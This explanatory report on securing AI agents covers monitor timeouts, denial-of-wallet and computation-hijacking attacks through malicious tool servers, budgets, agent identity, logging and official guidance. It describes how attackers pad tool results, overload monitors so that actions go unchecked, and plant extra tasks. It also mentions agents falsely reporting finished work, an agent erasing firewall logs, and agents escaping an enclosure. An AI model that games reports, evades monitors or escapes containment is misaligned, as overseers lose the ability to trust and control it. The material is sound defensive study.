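The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

1. Before ordering, the host saves the details and a unique key in a record marked "pending".
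2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The supplier's system stores the key with the order. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the original confirmation and creates no new order.
4. The host marks the record "placed".

If the host crashes after step 1, it can restart, find the pending record and resend the order with the same key. This works only if the supplier's system supports such keys. Otherwise, the host should look up recent orders before trying again, and ask a person if the result is unclear.

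An agent's model may respond to an error by writing a new order with slightly different wording. If the host gives every tool call a new key, the supplier will treat the reworded order as a second purchase. The host should therefore tie the key to the manager's request, so that one request for toner cannot produce two orders without approval.

A checkpoint saves the state of a task so that it can resume after a failure. It does not replace the key, because the host can still crash between placing an order and saving the checkpoint. A checkpoint that contains the whole context can also bring back the text that trapped the agent. It is safer to save a short record of completed actions and leave out the page the agent was reading when it stalled.

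The record of what an agent did should come from the host and the supplier, not from the model's own account. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes several agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

A circuit breaker keeps a failing service from stalling the rest of the task. After several failures in a row, the host stops calling the service for a while, then tries one call before resuming. Each supplier's website needs its own breaker, because with a single breaker for all web access, one hostile site could cut the assistant off from every other supplier.

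### Should the agent stop when its monitor does?

A host needs a rule for when the guardrail does not answer in time. The host can block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Zhou, Wang and colleagues tried both on ten shopping tasks with a 30-second limit.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
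| Attack, fail open | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be chance. The timeouts are more informative. When the host failed open, allowing actions whose safety checks had timed out, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, ten of them without a finished check. The user had asked for that purchase, but the checks would also have been missing for an unauthorized one. When the host failed closed, blocking actions whose checks had timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

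The main argument for failing closed is that if a host fails open, attackers can overload the monitor just before the action they want, so that it goes unchecked. But failing closed gives anyone who can overload the monitor an easy way to stop the work, and the main argument for failing open is that stopping sometimes does more harm than an unchecked action. The better choice depends on the task.

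| Task | If the monitor does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices on public websites, with no access to private data | Continue, up to a fixed number of pages | A mistake costs little, and nothing secret can leak |
| Paying a supplier or emailing an outsider | Stop and hold the action for a person | The firm may be unable to undo it, and a short delay is usually harmless |
| Deleting files or changing permissions | Stop | The damage may be permanent |
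| Warning staff that a medicine fridge is getting too warm | Send a fixed message to a fixed list of people | Silence is the greater danger, and the message leaves an attacker little to exploit |
| Moving a database between servers | Go to a safe state chosen in advance | Stopping halfway may leave neither copy usable |

If the agent continues, the host can still enforce spending limits, approved recipients and other fixed rules. These checks take almost no computing time, and a document cannot prolong them by triggering long deliberation. The office assistant can therefore keep comparing prices in a session without private data while orders wait.

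Attackers can also abuse the waiting list. If every timeout produces a request for approval, one hostile page can flood the office manager with requests, and people who get many requests tend to approve them without reading. After two or three timeouts involving the same page, the host should drop that page, send the manager a single notice, and let the assistant try another supplier.

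## Resource overuse: runaway costs with and without an attacker

The term "denial of wallet", for an attack that runs up the victim's bill, comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs small functions uploaded by customers on demand and charges for their running time. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as deliberately and continually calling such functions in large numbers until the bills exhaust the victim's finances.

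A flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server makes a serverless platform start more copies of the function, so the owner gets a large bill instead of an outage. Kelly and colleagues describe a slower attack using a "leech", a program that sends requests indefinitely at a rate too low for a firewall to detect. In one of their scenarios, a company uses a leech against a start-up, which mistakes the traffic for growth and borrows money before the traffic disappears. As of 2021, they knew of no publicly recorded attack.

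A limit on running time or request rates turns an attack that runs up costs back into denial of service, because an attacker who uses up the allowance shuts out the real customers.

Agents have the same problem. A single document or tool result can make the agent's own host send the requests, so an attacker does not need a leech.

### Why the bill grows faster than the work

Resending the history makes an agent's input grow with the square of the number of calls, as the office assistant's token counts showed. For *N* calls, with *P* tokens in the first and *T* added by each result,

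total input = *N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 3,000, 20 calls use 610,000 input tokens and 40 calls use about 2.4 million, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input.

A result also uses more tokens the earlier it arrives, because the model rereads it on every later call. If a 3,000-token page arrives after the first of 40 calls, the model reads it 39 times, or 117,000 tokens in total. It would read the page only once if it arrived just before the last call. An attacker therefore gains most by getting text into the context early.

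Zhang and colleagues observed this directly in a small test for *Persistent Billable State*. They added 400 tokens of padding to the first result a tool returned, and each of the three later calls read about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens.

Caching reduces this effect, because providers may charge less for text the model has recently processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20-call run would cost the same as 114,000 uncached tokens and the 40-call run the same as 349,000, so doubling the calls would roughly triple the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that input was the main cost of the coding agents it studied, even with caching.

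### A tool result that the host keeps paying for

The attacker in *Persistent Billable State* controls what an approved tool returns, but not the user's task, the tool's description or the host's settings. For the office assistant, the tool could be a catalogue service that pads each page of results and always indicates that there is another. Zhang and colleagues tested six variants. Some kept the padding constant, while others changed its format, started with a little and added more, sent the agent from tool to tool, or got the model to write long analyses.

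Across 243 runs with six families of models, the most extreme session read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first call contained. Costs were small in the 78 sessions that had a list price. The 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, and the nine harmless ones cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most.

The ratio of 14,293 is weaker evidence about the attack than it seems, because any long session that starts with a short request will have a high ratio. By the formula above, a run of 40 calls that starts with 2,000 tokens and has no attacker reads 1,210 times as many tokens in total as in its first call. The price comparison is also rough, because the harmless sessions had a different task.

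A fairer comparison held the number of turns at four. The simplest attack then raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another, while the variant that starts small did not raise it noticeably with either. The large sums therefore depend on keeping the agent running for more turns, which some attacks failed to do. On one model, the simplest attack never lasted more than two turns, and the variant that starts small consumed far more.

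A few dollars can still matter at scale. If a firm ran its assistant 20 times a day and every session cost as much as the average attacked session, it would lose about $16 a day. A software company with 10,000 sessions a day would pay $8,200 a day instead of $140, or about $3 million a year. Somebody would probably notice a bill nearly 60 times the usual size, but an attacker could make the increase harder to notice by poisoning only one session in a hundred. The bill would then rise by about 58%, which a growing company might attribute to new customers.

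The attacker gains no money from this, so the most likely motive is to hurt a competitor. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often such attacks would happen.

### Correct answers at many times the price

In *Persistent Billable State*, most of the waste came from text the model had to read. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the model write more. A malicious tool server returns the correct result only after the agent has made several calls with very long arguments, which the server presents as a normal part of the procedure.

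They tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66-fold. Average output under attack was always between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, so the ratio depended mostly on how much the model normally wrote. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task, compared with a completion rate of 84% to 100% without an attack.

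A check on the final answer misses this attack because the answer is correct and all the waste happens earlier. Zhou and colleagues also gave the full record of each run to safety models, which flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Those models look for harmful content, and a long, pointless argument passed to a tool doesn't count as harmful. A better check would compare the work done with what such a task normally takes. It could flag a run that used 60,000 output tokens to look up one price, regardless of what the tokens contained.

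All of this took place in a simulator, where the agent had little to do except call the tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a malicious skill to try a similar attack on a real installation of OpenClaw, the open-source agent. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which found an increase of 6 to 7 times. The revised version, which covers three models, found that input rose by 2.7 to 16.4 times.

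| Model | Input, normal request | Input, heaviest attack | Cost, normal | Cost, heaviest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | $0.19 | $1.01 |

These increases are much smaller than 658 times for two main reasons. First, a real agent has other tools. The malicious skill required long sequences of numbers, and the agents often wrote a short script to produce them instead of generating every number themselves. DeepSeek did this early on, so making the sequences 40 times longer hardly changed its input.

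The second reason is that OpenClaw has a much higher baseline. It sends its standing instructions, a catalogue of skills and descriptions of its tools with every call, so even a normal request uses tens of thousands of input tokens. The simulator's baseline was as low as 87 output tokens. The attack on OpenClaw still added between 100,000 and 250,000 input tokens to each request, a substantial amount even though the ratio looks modest.

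The most expensive run in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the heaviest attack, did not return the expected result. A host that records costs only for completed tasks would miss such runs.

### Stolen computation

Besides wasting the victim's money through denial of wallet, an attacker can use the victim's model for their own tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built a tool that does its advertised job correctly but adds an unrelated task to its results. The agent treats the extra task as part of the user's request and solves it, which gives the attacker free computation. The tool stays within its permissions because it is allowed to return text and use the network.

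This worked in 77.25% of attempts on average across four model families. It raised the victim's resource use by only 18.62%, and a thief wants the increase to be small so that the theft can continue.

Ordinary variation would easily hide an increase of that size. When Bai and colleagues had the same coding agent attempt the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. So a firm could not detect the theft from one session's bill. It might detect it by comparing the average cost over many sessions with figures from before it installed the tool, if it had them.

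Palo Alto Networks describes a more direct route through MCP sampling, a feature that lets a tool server ask the host's model to generate text. A malicious server can use up the firm's quota on outside work this way. Hosts that don't need sampling should turn it off, and others should track how many tokens each server uses through it.

*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) treats stolen computation as one case of "agent resource hijacking", in which an attacker gets an agent to use any valuable resource it can access. An agent may refuse to reveal a password or access key but still use it to carry out a stranger's request. A filter that searches outgoing text for secrets would not catch this, because the key never leaves the host.

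### Waiting for a task that never finishes

Some overuse occurs even though every component works correctly. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that a software company sells by subscription, so the company pays for the extra calls. The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool that accurately reports a status and an ordinary-sounding request to match.

In one test, the customer asked the agent to create a channel for a team, post a message and, before stopping, confirm that the staff directory had finished synchronising. When the directory was up to date, the agent made five calls, one of them a status check. When the status stayed pending, it made 42 calls, 38 of them status checks, and stopped only because it had reached its limit of 40 turns. It created the channel correctly in both cases.

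This was a deliberate attack on a simulated service, but the same thing could happen without bad intentions. On a Friday afternoon, an office manager could ask the assistant to order toner and "make sure the order has shipped". A person would check again on Monday, but an agent in a loop may check again immediately, and the model rereads the whole history with each check.

Further tests by Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to define "finished" so that the condition can be met. In a version where new directory updates kept arriving, the agent made 40 calls and hit its limit. When the tool checked only for the updates that existed at the first check, the agent finished normally after 22 calls.

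The host could save more by using ordinary code to check an order's status every hour, at almost no cost, and calling the model only when the status changes or a deadline passes.

Reviewing the tool in advance is less useful. Five security scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues gave them. Two research detectors, which examine a tool's behaviour or compare its code with its description, flagged one and three of them. Most of the tools did what their descriptions said, and the waste came from combining them with a particular request.

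### Runaway loops and expensive habits

Programming mistakes can cause the same waste. *When Agents Do Not Stop* examined the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. It confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and 65 of the loops could run up charges for model use.

The most common fault was a retry without a limit. In an example assistant from Nvidia, when the model returns an empty reply, the host adds a message asking for a real answer and tries again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each failed attempt makes the next one longer and more expensive. Other projects had a limit, but it covered only an inner loop, which an outer loop could restart.

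The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. This is not an estimate of how often agents run out of control, because a loop without a limit may still end normally every time, and the search covered only faults visible in the code.

Retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of overspending between 2023 and 2026, each backed by a public report from a user or developer. The incidents involve 21 agent frameworks and related projects. Khan warns that the catalogue cannot show how common such incidents are, since it includes only reported cases.

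Agents also waste money without getting stuck in a loop. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each, and found that token use could vary by up to 30 times between attempts at the same problem. The expensive attempts were no more successful than moderately priced ones, and involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

Models were also poor at giving up. Most used more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens per problem.

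Clear instructions reduce this waste. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full task specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%. The office manager would probably benefit from adding the printer model and the latest acceptable delivery date to the toner request.

### Load on other people's services

An agent's extra calls also use the resources of whoever receives them. An agent makes requests for one user's current task, so its traffic depends on the task and on whether it stops when it should. This is a different problem from bulk crawlers, which copy large numbers of pages for a search index or a training set.

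An agent can make a large number of requests even when its task is small. In one *OverServe* test, an attack raised Claude Sonnet 5's requests to a set of simulated apps from 29 to about 2,700, and the original task still succeeded. Had the apps been real, their operators would have received nearly a hundred times the normal traffic from a customer with a legitimate account. Of the 68 loops in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, five could use up the request limits of an outside service, which might then refuse requests from the firm's other programs too.

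Research agents, such as those Jeong and colleagues recorded, spread their requests over many sites. Each site may get only a few requests from one agent, but a popular site would get them from many people's agents at once.

None of these studies measured the effect on a real website. The *OverServe* apps were simulated, the loops were found by reading code, and Jeong and colleagues were studying privacy. The studies show that one agent can send a great many requests, but not how much of the load on public websites comes from agents.

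A service can protect itself by limiting requests from each account. When an agent reaches the limit, its host should pause before sending more requests. If the host just passes the error to the model, the model may retry immediately or look for the same data elsewhere, which moves the load to a different site.

### What limits and caps can do

Limits on request rates slow an attack but don't bound the total, so a leech can stay below them and keep using resources. A cap on steps, tokens or dollars does bound the total, but Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still worked under tight caps on tokens and tool calls, using as much of the allowance as it could. Such a cap is still worth having because it sets a maximum loss in advance.

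Choosing where to set the cap is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls, and it interrupted all 60 of the legitimate workflows they ran, which had 8 to 12 steps each. When they applied the limit only if the context was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none.

They had similar trouble with spending limits. They ran 24 legitimate workflows under a fixed cap of $0.10, and again under a cap that could rise to $0.16 when the host had verified progress.

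| | Fixed cap of $0.10 | Cap that could rise to $0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Workflows cut off by the cap | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per completed workflow | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The fixed cap saved about a cent per session but raised the cost of each completed workflow by half, because the firm still paid for the nine workflows that were interrupted. All nine had passed nine of their ten milestones. The test does not show that checking for progress helped, since a fixed cap of $0.16 might have worked just as well.

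Eight of the nine interruptions also happened when the fixed-cap session ran first, when less of its input was cached. The same task can therefore stay under a dollar cap in one run and exceed it in another. A firm should set its caps well above the normal cost of each kind of task, and have the host prompt a person before it abandons work that is nearly done.

Monitoring how fast the input grows can catch some attacks sooner. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that does this, and it triggered in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Together with caps on tokens, steps and spending, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed. An attacker who knows the detector's threshold can stay below it, so the researchers also constructed attacks in which the input grew slowly. The caps stopped these after at most about $0.105 of spending.

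### Shortening the history

Caps limit how much an agent can spend, while shortening the history reduces what each step costs. The host can shorten it by deleting old tool results or replacing them with summaries. Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with keeping the full history, using two providers. On tasks where old results accumulated, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more.

Deletion was cheap but often made the task impossible. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 after deletion with either provider. Given summaries instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full history.

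Ordinary software wrote these summaries by extracting facts, without calling a model again. Extraction removes an attacker's padding and leaves less room for a planted instruction than a model's free-form summary does. It works best when the developer knows in advance which facts matter. For a supplier's page, the host could keep the product, price, delivery date and web address and drop the rest. Deciding what to keep from a long email about a disputed invoice would be harder.

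### Who should own the budget

The model is a poor choice for limiting its own resource use. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict how many tokens they would use on a task. The predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. A malicious page may also cause the model to treat the extra work as necessary.

Tool servers cannot enforce the budget either, because each one has access only to its own calls, and a malicious server sometimes causes the overuse. The model provider can count tokens but does not know what the task is worth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the host should enforce the budget, because it can track the task, the spending so far and whether another call is about to happen. The developers of a widely used MCP software kit gave the same answer when the researchers reported their findings to them.

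Agents that share a budget can spend the same remaining dollar twice if they act at the same time. In Khan's tests, a shared budget without protection against this went over its limit in all 30 runs. With a lock that let only one agent update the balance at a time, the budget never went over its limit.

The host should also reserve the money before each call, because checking the cap afterwards can stop only the next call. This requires estimating the cost in advance. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a host using it may refuse calls that it could have afforded. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call.

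Reasoning models are harder to budget for because providers charge for the hidden text in which these models work through a problem, and according to Khan, the usual output limit does not cover that text. The host needs to use the provider's settings for reasoning effort and leave a larger margin in the budget.

Firms can't rely on their tools to supply these controls. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and related software. Only 17 had any verified safeguard against excessive growth, repetition or spending, and only one limited cost. Some operators may have set limits outside the code, which the audit would have missed. If the host is responsible for the budget, the low number also partly reflects a sensible division of labour, but this works only if the host actually sets one. A firm that installs an agent should find out where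 the budget is set, and put a monthly ceiling on its account with the model provider in case the host's accounting fails.

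## Which established security practices carry over

A monthly spending ceiling protects an agent's account as well as it protects a phone contract, because it stops the spending whatever the reason. A limit on requests per minute protects it less well, because it assumes that requests cost roughly the same, and one request to an agent can set off forty calls. Both practices are long established, and the difference lies in what each assumes about the system it protects. Other practices can be judged in the same way, and four assumptions recur:

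- The system can tell instructions from data.
- The defender knows the task in advance.
- The checker behaves predictably.
- Cost follows the number of requests.

Agents break all four, but to different degrees. Nearly every agent breaks the first, because its job includes following instructions it finds while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that tool descriptions and skills work only if the model obeys them.

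Fixed permissions suit an agent that only sorts invoices into three folders, because its task is known in advance. They are harder to set for an office assistant, whose task changes with every request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

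Defenders often break the third assumption themselves by using a model as the checker. A host that compares an order with a €500 limit is still predictable. A defence can rely on chance, as cryptography does, if the odds of failure have a small, known bound. Someone guessing a 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success per guess, and no choice of wording improves those odds. A model that checks actions has no such known bound, and attackers can search for text that makes it fail more often.

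The fourth assumption was always an approximation. It was accurate enough for most websites, but for agents it can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

| Verdict | Practice | What it assumes | What changes with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds as it is | Encryption | The attacker lacks the key | Nothing, though sizes and timing leak without padding |
| Holds as it is | Authentication | Only the right party can use the credential | The agent needs a credential of its own |
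| Holds as it is | Secret storage | The program holding the secret does not reveal it | The secret stays in the host, out of the context |
| Holds as it is | Patching | The flaw is in code that someone can fix | Nothing for the host and tools; no patch fully cures prompt injection |
| Holds as it is | Output escaping | The program displaying the text follows a fixed grammar | The model's reply counts as untrusted text |
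| Holds once adapted | Least privilege | The task is known | Permissions follow the task and what the agent has read |
| Holds once adapted | Sandboxing | The task is known | The boundary includes every service the agent can reach |
| Holds once adapted | Logging | Instructions come from the user, not from data | The log includes what the model read |
| Holds once adapted | Rate limits | Cost follows requests | Limits cover tokens, steps and money |
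| Holds once adapted | Incident response | A replay predictably shows whether a fix works | Responders need many replays and must search the agent's memory |
| Not enough alone | Input validation | Instructions can be told from data | It still rejects an order for minus three boxes, but not a persuasive email |
| Not enough alone | Fixed permissions | The task is known | They are too broad for some requests and too narrow for others |
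| Not enough alone | Approval prompts | The checker is predictable | People approve most of what they see |

### Giving each agent its own identity

Authentication means proving who is making a request. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If the office manager does this, suppliers cannot tell the assistant's orders from the manager's, and the firm cannot block the assistant without also blocking the manager.

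Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person it works for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separate keys or certificates for each agent. The firm should also keep a register of authorised agents and refuse any agent or key that is not on it.

Many agents instead carry an API key, a string that works for anyone who has it and often gives access to everything a service offers. NIST notes that people leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A short-lived token is safer. For the toner order, it could work like this:

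1. The office manager signs in and asks for two boxes of toner.
2. The host proves its own identity to an authorisation server and asks to act for the manager.
3. The server issues a signed token that names the assistant and the manager. The token works only with one supplier's ordering system, allows one order of up to €500, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The supplier's system checks the signature, the limits and the expiry time before accepting the order.

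OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for delegating access, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer limits on that access. The supplier has to support both. If the access token is short-lived, a thief who finds it in a log after it expires cannot use it. To protect the token before then, the server can tie it to a private key, so that the host must prove with each request that it holds the key.

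Services should check permission on every call, not only when the agent starts. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical support agent that stores its permissions at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can use those old permissions to reach customer accounts, billing and refunds.

Authentication does not show whose instructions an agent is following. If the office assistant follows malicious instructions on a supplier's web page, the host will still present a valid token. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's authority. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action. Narrow token permissions limit what an attacker can do in these cases, whereas a short expiry time mainly limits how long a stolen token can be used.

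Identity is harder to manage outside a firm's own systems. An online shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password, and NIST describes work on standards for this as early-stage. Even inside a firm, it is unsettled whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. A permanent identity makes it easier to notice a change in behaviour over months, while a temporary one is less useful to a thief. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft that raised this question drew over 600 formal responses.

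### Records that tie an action to its cause

An ordinary log records who was logged in and which command ran. That is usually enough, because the person who was logged in gave the command. An agent's action may have its origin in anything the model read, so the host has to record more. For a toner order, it could save:

- the assistant's identity, the model version and the standing instructions
- the manager's request and any approval
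- every item in the context, with its source and time of arrival
- the tool call, the policy's decision and the token used
- the supplier's reply

If an AI assistant orders six boxes when a manager asked for two, a conventional log would record only the order and the account that placed it. A log that also includes the pages the assistant read would let an investigator find the supplier's page that mentioned six.

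This record narrows down the causes but doesn't prove which one was responsible. The investigator could rerun the session without the suspicious page, but *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore, warns that the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the six-box order appears in 3 of 20 reruns with the page and in none of 20 without it. If the page made no difference, all three orders would still appear in the reruns with the page about 12% of the time. The investigator would need more reruns to be confident, and so would a developer checking that a fix works.

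These logs can also become very large, because the host resends the history with each call. In the earlier example of 40 calls, only 119,000 of the 2.4 million tokens the model reads are distinct. The host can store each item once and refer to it by its hash in later entries, which preserves the full record at about a twentieth of the size.

An agent must not be able to change its own logs. Guidance from ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

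The host can also chain the entries with hashes, as AEX does for streamed responses, to expose a missing or altered entry. An attacker who controls the host could rebuild the whole chain, so the firm should regularly send the latest hash to a separate machine.

### Adapting least privilege and incident response

David C of the UK's NCSC passes on a way to adapt least privilege to AI models. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. For example, an assistant that has read a supplier's email should not be allowed to spend the firm's money, because the supplier isn't allowed to.

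Applying this rule doesn't require judging whether the email is hostile. Applied strictly, it would also stop the assistant from ordering toner after comparing prices on suppliers' websites. The firm could again split the work between two sessions. The first would read the pages and return only a product number and a price. The host would check both, and the second session would then place the order.

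Incident response needs to change because the harmful text may outlast the session. Restarting the office assistant does not help if a planted instruction is still in its notes or in the backup the firm restores. The firm should stop the host, revoke the assistant's tokens, save the context and logs, and search the notes for anything else from the same source before restarting the assistant.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It divides incident handling into preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

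The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection do not count, because an attacker instructed them. If the office assistant pays the wrong supplier through its own error, that could be a control incident, but not if injected instructions on a web page caused the payment. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but the firm can apply it only if its log records what the assistant had read. The firm may also have to respond before it knows the cause.

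### Should security depend on the model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that defenders should treat the model as untrusted and enforce rules outside it. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately misleading pictures, but attackers repeatedly got past those defences. The paper describes the same pattern with language models. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can optimise against each model separately and get past both.

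The paper also examines eleven real attacks on agents. By its count, all eleven violated secure information flow and six violated least privilege. This is good evidence that the established principles describe how agents fail, but weaker evidence that applying them would have stopped the attacks. The researchers chose the cases and analysed them afterwards, and nobody rebuilt the eleven products with the missing controls and attacked them again.

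The paper also discusses the objection that robust models and model-based defences may be enough. The best support for this view is the fall in measured injection success. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 than against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Rigid rules also stop legitimate work. CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved the number of banking runs it completed. A model can also judge requests that no rule covers.

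Low attack success rates may not hold against a better attacker, as Gray Swan's longer-trained one showed against Claude Opus 5. The paper also objects that requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so even a model that resists every attack may misjudge what the user authorised. Rules have the same problem, because someone has to translate the user's wishes into them.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. The paper accepts that model-level defences can prevent many attacks and that outside controls have costs, and it favours using both. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model can be the only barrier. A rough formula helps here:

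expected loss ≈ *n* · *p* · *L*

Better models lower the chance that each attack attempt succeeds, and rules enforced outside the model lower the loss from each success, but attackers choose how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An outside rule that limits orders to €1,000 a month holds however many attempts there are.

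But a spending limit can't stop a quote from leaking, and no simple rule will catch a bad choice between two approved suppliers. In those cases a lower *p* may be the main protection. For an assistant that can spend money, outside rules still seem clearly the stronger protection, with a robust model as a valuable second layer.

A fair test would compare a strong model alone, a weaker model behind rules enforced outside it, and a strong model behind those same rules, using the same tasks and the same adaptive attacker. It would report harmful actions, completed tasks and requests for approval. The paper claims that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation of instructions and data, but this is a conjecture, and the test could provide evidence against it. If attacks on the strong model alone still rarely succeeded as the attacker's budget grew a hundredfold, the case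 for relying on models would be much stronger.

A third group doubts that any enclosure can hold a sufficiently capable agent. The July break-in at Hugging Face strengthened that doubt because OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws. Each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders have to find them first. In their October guidance, the US agencies tell developers to assume, when building controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

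*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that incident to incomplete containment, but acknowledges that complete containment is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

Developers could help settle this disagreement by having increasingly capable agents try to escape from small enclosures with few services. If agents kept escaping after developers had removed every unnecessary component, the doubters would be right. More escapes from large systems would not settle it, because both sides expect them.

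### What official guidance recommends

The official documents of 2025 and 2026 agree on the main points. David C and the Singapore paper hold that no current defence reliably stops prompt injection, so defenders should limit what a hijacked agent can do. According to the joint guidance led by ASD's ACSC, input controls give only partial protection. All three, and the US agencies' October practices, recommend restricted access and close monitoring. David C aligned the NCSC's recommendations with a baseline standard for AI security from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

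The joint guidance is the most cautious. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Taken literally, this would rule out an office assistant that reads confidential quotes and spends up to €500 without asking.

The joint guidance also conflicts with NIST's advice on approval. It suggests human checkpoints for actions where errors could have serious consequences, including network egress (any traffic that leaves the organisation). An assistant comparing toner prices could need dozens of approvals for one task. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow", and compares this to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim accepts one. NIST's concern fits the evidence better. The firm should list the sites or kinds of request that need approval, rather than asking about every page.

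Much of the US work is unfinished. NIST is preparing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the remedies for those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. The October practices are voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests.

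There is little evidence that following this advice as a whole makes agents safer. The joint guidance reports no trial of its recommendations, and it describes gaps in current evaluation methods that make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible." The Singapore paper finds no agreed benchmarks, risk measures or incident-response procedures for agents. In February, Booth and colleagues were still asking whether a laboratory demonstration of agent identity would be useful. The US agencies tell developers to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them.

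Researchers have tested some of the recommendations, and the most traditional ones did not always perform best. The joint guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions and a second agent to check tasks against policy. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a model checking commands blocked far more of the dangerous ones than people did. Nobody had designed those commands to fool the model, so a skilled attacker might narrow the gap.
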